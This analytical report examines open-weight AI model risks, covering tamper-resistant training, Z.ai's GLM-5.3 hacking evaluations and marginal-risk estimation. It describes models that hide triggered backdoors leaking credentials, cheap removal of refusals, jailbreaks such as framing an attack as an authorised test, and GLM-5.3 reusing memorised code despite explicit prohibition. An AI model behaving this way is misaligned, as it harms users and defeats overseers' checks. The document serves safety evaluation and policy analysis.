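Developers have to filter training data before they train a model, so filtering can't help with a model that already exists. Tamper-resistant training can be applied to a finished model. Unlike refusal training, it rewards the model for still behaving well after an attack.

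In each round, a simulated attacker alters the model to bring out harmful answers. The training then adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

error on harmless tasks + *w* × the attacker's success on harmful tasks

The developer chooses *w*. If it is too low, the attack keeps working, and if it is too high, the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. In TAR, the simulated attacker changes the model's weights, as a real one would. In latent adversarial training, it disturbs the model's activations, the internal signals that a prompt sets off. A related method, circuit breaking, changes the activations that harmful text produces until they no longer resemble the originals, and keeps those for harmless text as they were. It does this without a simulated attacker.

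Researchers measure how well a safeguard resists removal by fine-tuning the protected model on harmful material and checking at intervals whether the harmful ability has returned. The longer the ability takes to return, the better the protection. Researchers also check that the model can still do ordinary work, and that the protection survives fine-tuning on harmless text, which many companies do to adapt a model to their needs.

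In later tests, other researchers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Two teams found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and also made models less fluent. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company could accidentally remove the protection while teaching a model its house style. This is probably because this kind of training mostly hides abilities that the model still has.

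However, circuit breaking helped with filtering's main weakness. The table shows how the two defences performed against further training on biothreat text, a supplied passage containing the answer, and both at once.

| Defence | Further training | Supplied passage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Mostly held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Mostly held | Held | Failed |

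Using the two together helps a developer because they stop different attacks, but an attacker with some training skill and a good library would get past both. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that a model that had learned false information would be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. It didn't work, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

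### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as a laboratory method for altering a virus. A model can do nearly all its ordinary work without that method. Filtering did much less against bad tendencies such as abusiveness, which don't require rare facts. The team attacked models that others had trained without toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

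Hacking is mostly a skill, and ordinary programming teaches a lot of it. A programmer fixing a security flaw and an attacker looking for one to exploit both read the code, work out how it could go wrong and run it to check. A model can also try an attack on a computer, see it fail and try again, so it may rediscover a trick that was missing from its training data. It has no similarly quick way to test whether a biological virus would grow.

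Moonshot's experience with its Kimi models fits this explanation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot added general training after the first stage. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody had set out to train a hacker, but the security tasks suggest that some of the training targeted these skills more directly.

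Thinking Machines Lab is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general ability, either by selecting the training data or by changing the model afterwards. It focuses mainly on capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, a description that fits biology better than hacking. The lab calls this separation an active research question and does not claim to have a solution, so the testing of Inkling gives no evidence that it works.

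Anthropic has been working on the same problem with GRAM, an experimental method for limiting access to abilities with both good and bad uses. It has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. Anthropic also warns that some of these abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including data filtering, can separate them cleanly.

### Chinese models with reduced hacking ability

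Three large Chinese developers, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, released models with weaker offensive cyber skills in late 2026, after the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of such technology, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The proposal may not explain all three cases. The commerce ministry published it on 16 October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Moonshot announced its model eight days later and had probably decided what to leave out well before then.

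Moonshot published the best evidence. It removed security-related data from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept the general coding tasks. It then tested how often the model could take control of programs with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel, within three attempts. Maier reports that the released version succeeded in 81.0 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the security-related data.

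Companies rarely publish comparisons like this, and this one is useful even though the effect was small. The model lost fewer than ten tasks in every hundred. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the reduced model is weaker than the one Moonshot could have released but stronger than the one people already had. Kimi K3 was already capable of harm. When UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

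Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It claims that K3.1 Pro meets this test because it is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This aim is more modest than making the model safe, and the limit, like DeepSeek's tiers, loosens as other companies' models improve.

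The removal may also be easy to reverse. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it probably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues got their durable results by training models from scratch on filtered data, so these provide little evidence about filtering that starts later in training.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores when it announced the model. The company promised to release the weights by 4 November, which would let others test the model's capabilities. But outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison without its internal test and the version of the model trained on the full data.

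Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defence, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of cyberattacks, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. They did find that it had extensive knowledge of biology but was less able than some of the most advanced models to design open-ended experiments, UA.News reports in *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*. Tencent promised to publish a safety report along with the weights.

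Accounts of the launch include no score for a version trained on the excluded material, so it is hard to tell how much the filter achieved; Hy4 might have been mediocre at hacking even without it. Hy4 had two outside assessments before Tencent published the weights, so it has had more scrutiny than K3.1 Pro had at its launch. Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI, one of the assessors, called the removal of offensive training material a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae.

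Tencent had already published the weights of a preview version. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, the company acknowledged known problems and wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". Releasing early is a sensible way to find out that a model reasons for too long, one of the problems Tencent listed, but a poor way to find out that it is good at hacking, because the preview's weights stay available whatever Tencent removes from the final version.

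Alibaba took the most effective precaution by withholding the weights. Ding and Anderson report that it launched the newest model in its flagship Qwen series with reduced offensive skills, and that users cannot download the full version. Outsiders can test the model only as a hosted service, so they cannot easily tell whether Alibaba weakened the model itself or just put better filters in front of it.

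### What passes to the organisation that runs the model

A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers takes over work that the developer of a closed model would do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance on this work that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. The guidance lists 30 types of risk, from data leaks to bias.

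Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check where a model came from before they test how it behaves. People often repackage and redistribute open models, and a changed copy may have lost its original safeguards. A cryptographic signature lets an organisation check its copy:

1. The developer runs the weight file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key.
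2. The organisation calculates the fingerprint of the file it downloaded.
3. It uses the developer's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprints match.

Changing even one weight changes the model file's fingerprint. If the developer did not sign the file, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

Testing can't replace this check, because a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the behaviour. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. The model worked as a coding assistant until the trigger appeared, then leaked the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu's European research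 arm planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters.

A signature would show whether someone had altered a copy in this way after publication, but not whether the developer's original already contained a backdoor. Most developers keep their training data private, so an organisation has little way to rule this out and has to decide how far to trust the developer. It can also limit the damage by denying the model access to passwords or systems that it does not need.

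A model file can be dangerous to open. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code on the computer that loads the file, and attackers have exploited this. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, warns that a download site's scans do not guarantee that a file is safe.

Once the model is running, the organisation also has to provide the service layer. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who can use the model and how often, and human oversight. An organisation can update these safeguards in a day or so, while a developer may need much longer to retrain a model and distribute new weights. The organisation also has to watch for newly reported weaknesses, because attackers read the same reports.

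An organisation that customises its model has to retest the safeguards. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its normal performance intact. Checking only that the model still summarises documents correctly will not reveal this. Large companies can hire people to do this testing, but a small clinic probably can't, and it may be safer using the same model through a host that handles the filtering and monitoring.

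## The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the claim that open-weight releases are rushed. The company held back the weights for about two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking skill. At least four outside organisations have tested the model since, so readers can compare what Z.ai promised with what people downloaded.

### The model before it

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, in Beijing in 2019. The company released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026; CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the date as 16 June. The company published coding scores for the model but, according to CAISI, no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

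CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the release. It found that the model hacked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found the two models comparable on narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that turns a flaw in a program into control over it, without an openly malicious framing. The exploit result matters more than the refusals because criminals have little reason to reveal a criminal purpose.

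Security researchers were worried at the time. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that automated hacking was becoming cheaper because GLM-5.2 could work as an agent about as well as leading American models and cost roughly half as much to run.

Much of the later argument depends on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, along with the patch that fixed each one. The model builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns credit for up to 16 markers of progress, from crashing the program to running any code of its choice. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported scores of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was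 then the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested, a month before the release of GLM-5.3. It did not manage to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

### What Z.ai did with the two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and greatly expanded post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after it has learned from text, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company said that the model's hacking skill had grown faster than expected. Axios reported that the company had deliberately given the model hacking tasks to practise on, so some improvement was to be expected.

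Z.ai published cyber results for GLM-5.3, which it had not done for GLM-5.2. By its own measurements, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour budget, compared with 29 for its predecessor. Headlines focused on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on it and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That comparison makes GLM-5.3 look better than it is, because CyberGym does not separate strong models from weaker ones very well. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2 percent, and CAISI still found it well behind the best closed models at hacking.

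Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available immediately through its coding products and API. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that the company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for selected partners and verified users. Z.ai promised to release the weights in about two weeks, after more tests and stronger safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing open weights.

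Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training could carry over to downloaded copies of the model. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

The weights came out about two weeks later. Accounts differ on the licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists it as the MIT licence, which sets no special terms for very large companies. The difference hardly matters for safety, because commercial terms would not deter an attacker.

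Z.ai published its scores when it announced the model, before the extra tests. Outsiders later ran the same benchmark on the released model, which gives a rough check on whether Z.ai had reduced the model's hacking ability in the meantime. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the figures for GLM-5.3 on a 16-point scale, and the table shows them as percentages.

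| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, before the delay | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI, after publication of the weights | 21.4% | About 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, after publication of the weights | 21.0% | 52.1% |

CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed only one, which probably explains CAISI's higher figure for GLM-5.3. These differences could conceal a small reduction in hacking ability, but not a large one. The model that people downloaded could hack about as well as the one Z.ai had considered too risky to publish immediately.

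There is little sign that Z.ai fixed the model's failure to refuse either. In October the AI security company Irregular put the official release through 13 simulated attacks, and it refused none of the tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). CAISI had published the same finding about GLM-5.2 on 17 July, four weeks before Z.ai announced the new model, so Z.ai had a public description of the problem and could have copied the test.

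Z.ai may have left the weakness in on purpose. Defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, and a model that refuses to help attackers will often refuse defenders too. Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models had declined to help. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an "open shield" for defenders and offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws. Someone who wants a model for defensive work may consider it a feature that GLM-5.3 doesn't refuse these requests. If Z.ai saw it that way, more weeks of testing would have changed nothing, because the company and its critics disagree about what the model should refuse.

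### Too little time for the patches

Before the announcement, Z.ai worked extensively with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used Z.ai's systems to look for flaws in real software and counted 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, after experts had removed duplicates and false alarms. Z.ai rated 1,097 of these as medium or high severity. It set up a public ledger to track them.

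When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws. It was keeping the rest confidential while it notified the projects, which is normal and responsible. But it had also promised to publish the weights in two weeks. Anyone with enough computing power could then use the model to search the same code and find some of the same flaws, possibly before the maintainers had fixed them. Many of those maintainers are probably volunteers, and a fix also has to reach everyone who runs the software.

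Anthropic handled a similar problem differently in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These defenders had about four months before an open-weight model with similar skills appeared, while Z.ai's partners had two weeks after the announcement, plus whatever time they had spent with the model before it. If the delay was meant to let people repair their software, it was much too short. Two weeks is easier to defend if the purpose was only to check the model, although CAISI had needed three weeks to assess GLM-5.2.

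### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

Anthropic published its report on 29 September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3's success rate of 12 percent is far below the figures in the table above because Anthropic gave no credit for partial progress. The difference of six exploits could easily be chance, so the two models were about equal on this test.

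Anthropic also ran its own benchmark of 100 randomly selected tasks, which require a model to take control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none. With so few successes, even the difference between 4 percent and zero could be partly luck, but the same jump appears on ExploitBench across many more attempts, which makes it more convincing.

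Researchers then worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic did this on isolated machines. The session is better evidence of practical danger than a benchmark of old flaws, although skilled researchers took part and an amateur might have achieved much less with the same model.

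When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings in the software that passes tasks to the model, mostly to do with whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and tested the same model again. The average rose to 8.34, and GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels on eight tasks, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who relied on the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was safer than GLM-5.2.

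Assessments can also go out of date quickly. On 2 October the institute reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for weeks. It published a corrected assessment on 30 October.

Irregular's simulated attacks were harder. The model had to choose a route through a network, move between machines and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. In its own assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable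 open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems.

That estimate is consistent with Anthropic's comparison. Mythos Preview dates from April, so a model that matched it in August was about four months behind. Press reports of "Mythos-class" hacking were accurate in this sense, but by then Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model.

日本時事新聞 reports the Japanese institute's caution that its test ran V8 alone, without the barriers that a real browser puts around it, so success does not amount to taking over somebody's computer. The flaws were also public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen the fixes, or even the exploits, in training. Irregular found signs of this in another test, where the model had to spot flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had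 drawn on a remembered copy of the code. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade this. This makes the absolute scores less reliable, but it probably has less effect on comparisons between models, because closed models use remembered code too.

### Objections to Anthropic's report

Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list on the stock market, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it stood to gain if a cheap rival looked dangerous. That is a good reason to check its figures, but other sources support the ones on hacking ability. CAISI and the Japanese institute both found a large jump from GLM-5.2, and Z.ai, which had no incentive to make its model look harmful, had already claimed the same jump. CAISI's work also supports ranking GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models.

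Anthropic's statement that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" has less independent support. Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused plainly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, so it did have safeguards. But in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques defeated them 64 to 100 percent of the time, and a cheaply altered copy refused very little while keeping most of its normal abilities. CAISI's assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 partly supports this. It found that the model would build exploits if nobody mentioned a malicious purpose, and it warned that anyone hosting an open-weight model could remove its refusals. The exact failure rates, however, come only from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, but this compares a downloadable file with a guarded service, and almost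 any open-weight model would do worse.

Tom's Hardware also found the removal of refusals unsurprising, because altered copies of open models are common, and argued that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. The first point is fair, but people worry about GLM-5.3 because it has more skill than earlier open models once the refusals are gone. The computing requirement rules out an amateur with a laptop, but not a criminal group with money. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters, about a third as many as Inkling, which runs on eight top-end chips. An attacker can rent such chips or use a hosting company that does little to vet its customers. Japan's AI Safety Institute estimated that all 41 ExploitBench tasks had cost $679 at ordinary usage prices, or about $17 each.

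Anthropic concedes in the same report that defenders also gain. A small software project that cannot afford a security team, or does not qualify for a restricted American model, can now look for flaws in its own code. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends largely on which side moves faster. Fixing flaws appears to take much longer than finding them, since Z.ai had found 2,383 that it had not yet disclosed.

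Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. Its main argument at the launch was that an open world leaves systems exposed to attack and therefore needs open defences. This is a reasonable case for publishing a strong model at some point, but it does not explain why two weeks was enough.

### How the case bears on the four claims

The claim that developers test too little fits GLM-5.3 only partly. Z.ai measured the model's hacking ability, published alarming scores and told the public that the model was risky, which was an improvement on its handling of GLM-5.2. Its failure was in how it used the tests. Z.ai announced roughly when it would release the model before it had finished testing, so it was treating the tests as a step to complete before release. It is hard to see what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai's stated reason for waiting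 also concerned only hacking, although CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Z.ai certainly faced competition. Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 within weeks, and GLM-5.3 followed its predecessor by only two months, a pace that Bloomberg described as "iterating fast", according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Z.ai also had to consider its investors. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong, and it was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. By late June its shares had risen more than 2,000 percent, largely on enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. CAISI puts its market value in mid-July at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. A company with that valuation has to keep persuading investors that it will grow very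 fast.

None of this proves that investors or rivals set the length of the delay. Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 percent on the day it announced GLM-5.3, but the drop could have had many causes, and one day's trading is no guide to what managers were thinking weeks earlier. Waiting also cost Z.ai fairly little, because it could sell access to the hosted model in the meantime. A company with no rivals might still have chosen two weeks if it believed that open release helps defenders.

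The case supports the claim about repair much better. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights came out, Anthropic after a month, and Irregular and the Japanese institute after about two months. Each could have sent its findings to Z.ai during the delay if it had had the model then. Now the findings can improve only a successor model or the filters a host applies. Z.ai gave early access mainly to partners who used the model to find flaws in software. It could easily have asked some of them to try to break the model's safeguards and let them publish their results before release.

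On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, which implied that attackers would use the model quickly. But a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it, let alone trace it to a particular model.

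## How much open weights add to the risk of misuse

Only the marginal risk of an open release counts against it, meaning the harm beyond what attackers could have done without it. If investigators traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3, critics would say that Z.ai should have kept the weights private, but the attacker might have done just as well with Kimi K3, a jailbroken closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

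### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method with six steps, which an analyst applies to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
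3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add harm that the existing defences do not stop.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

The fourth step requires comparing the open model with a baseline, such as web search, older software or a closed model with safeguards. The result may depend on which baseline the analyst chooses. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since people can jailbreak it too.

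They checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six incomplete. A biosecurity paper warned that untrained people could obtain pandemic pathogens, but it did not compare the model's help with what the same people could find online. Another paper described personalised scam emails written with AI but did not examine whether they would get past email filters. A third showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of spreading it, which is probably larger. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered every step. The other six may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

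Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the added risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and a non-expert can then use it on a phone or laptop. Images made this way had already harmed real people by 2024. Some of the co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so it is to their credit that one of the two results went against open release.

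Kapoor and colleagues' result on software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully used an open model to automate the search for such flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

### A worked example

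The numbers in this example are invented. A company is deciding whether to publish a model that could help criminals extort money from businesses. Each successful attack does $1 million of harm, and the expected harm in a year is:

attackers × (1 − chance of being blocked) × chance of success if not blocked × harm per success

| What the attackers use | Attackers | Chance of being blocked | Chance of success if not blocked | Expected harm |
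|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 1,000 | 0% | 1% | $10 million |
| A hosted closed model | 1,000 | 90% | 15% | $15 million |
| An older open-weight model | 1,000 | 0% | 2% | $20 million |
| The new open-weight model | 1,500 | 0% | 4% | $60 million |

The new model attracts 500 extra attackers because it makes the work easier. Without the release, attackers' best option would be the older open-weight model, and the harm would be $20 million. The marginal risk of the release is therefore $40 million. Attributing the full $60 million to the new model, or comparing it only with ordinary tools, would overstate its effect.

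If businesses use the new model to find and fix their own weaknesses, and this cuts the attackers' chance of success to 3 percent, the expected harm falls to $45 million and the marginal risk to $25 million. If another company has already published an equally good model, the marginal risk is zero.

The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the chance of success with the new model could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, the marginal risk before any new defences ranges from $10 million to $100 million. Laboratory tests help estimate that chance, although success in a test does not guarantee success against a real company.

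### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

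One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of hacking, and the hardest were for specialists with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

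The institute also tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack alone. Its simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

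UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-guarded company. Epoch AI's separate estimate for cyber skills, six to seven months, is near the top of UK AISI's range.

The institute warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI later put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, which suggests that open models can match that jump.

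Open models were also much cheaper to use. UK AISI calculated the price of one attack run of 100 million tokens, and the last column of the table shows how many such runs $1,000 would buy.

| Model | Cost of one run | Full runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model also made less progress in each run. But an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts against many targets does not need a high success rate.

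According to 4o4-ai's summary of his argument, *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert objects that critics of open models treat downloaded weights as enough for an attack and forget the computing power and software needed to use them. At these prices, computing power is not much of an obstacle to someone who uses a hosting company, although the host could notice the attack and close the account.

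### The gap as time for defenders

Once a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders have a few months before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic tried to use that time through Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April 2026 to look for software flaws. The defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared.

Whether four months is enough depends on how long it takes to find a flaw and get the fix to users. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders take one month to find a flaw, the software's maintainers take two months to fix it, and users take three months to install the fix, for a total of six months. With a seven-month gap, users have the fix a month before attackers can find the flaw with an open model, but with a four-month gap, attackers can find it two months before the fix is fully installed, while many users are still exposed.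 The three-month narrowing that UK AISI measured could therefore matter a lot.

The time also helps some defenders more than others. A software company in the programme can start work at once, while a hospital outside it has to wait for its suppliers and may never learn that it was exposed. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* reports that Taiwan's cybersecurity agency responded to the new closed models by urging companies and government bodies to improve basic protection, which they can do without access to Mythos Preview.

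Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are generally about six months ahead of open ones and predicts that this lead will last, because it has been stable for several years. UK AISI's results are a reason to doubt this, at least in hacking.

### Attacks that researchers have documented

Real attacks show who is using AI to cause harm, but they are weaker evidence about open weights than some headlines suggest. The most prominent case is a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which the Israeli security company Dream described in August. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that, over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records. The agents also scanned the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

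Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, report that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies from overseas, but described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Dream declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter, so it is hard to check how much the agents did alone. Dream acknowledged that such a system takes careful adjustment and more work than simply running a model. Several experts suspect hackers from China, but according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, no second security company had confirmed a link to a Chinese state body.

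It is also unclear whether open weights played any part. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, programs that let a model use other software and carry out long tasks. They work with closed models too. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hackers got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. They would not have needed that story if they had removed the model's refusals. The agents relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems, so the attack probably did not require a particularly strong model either.

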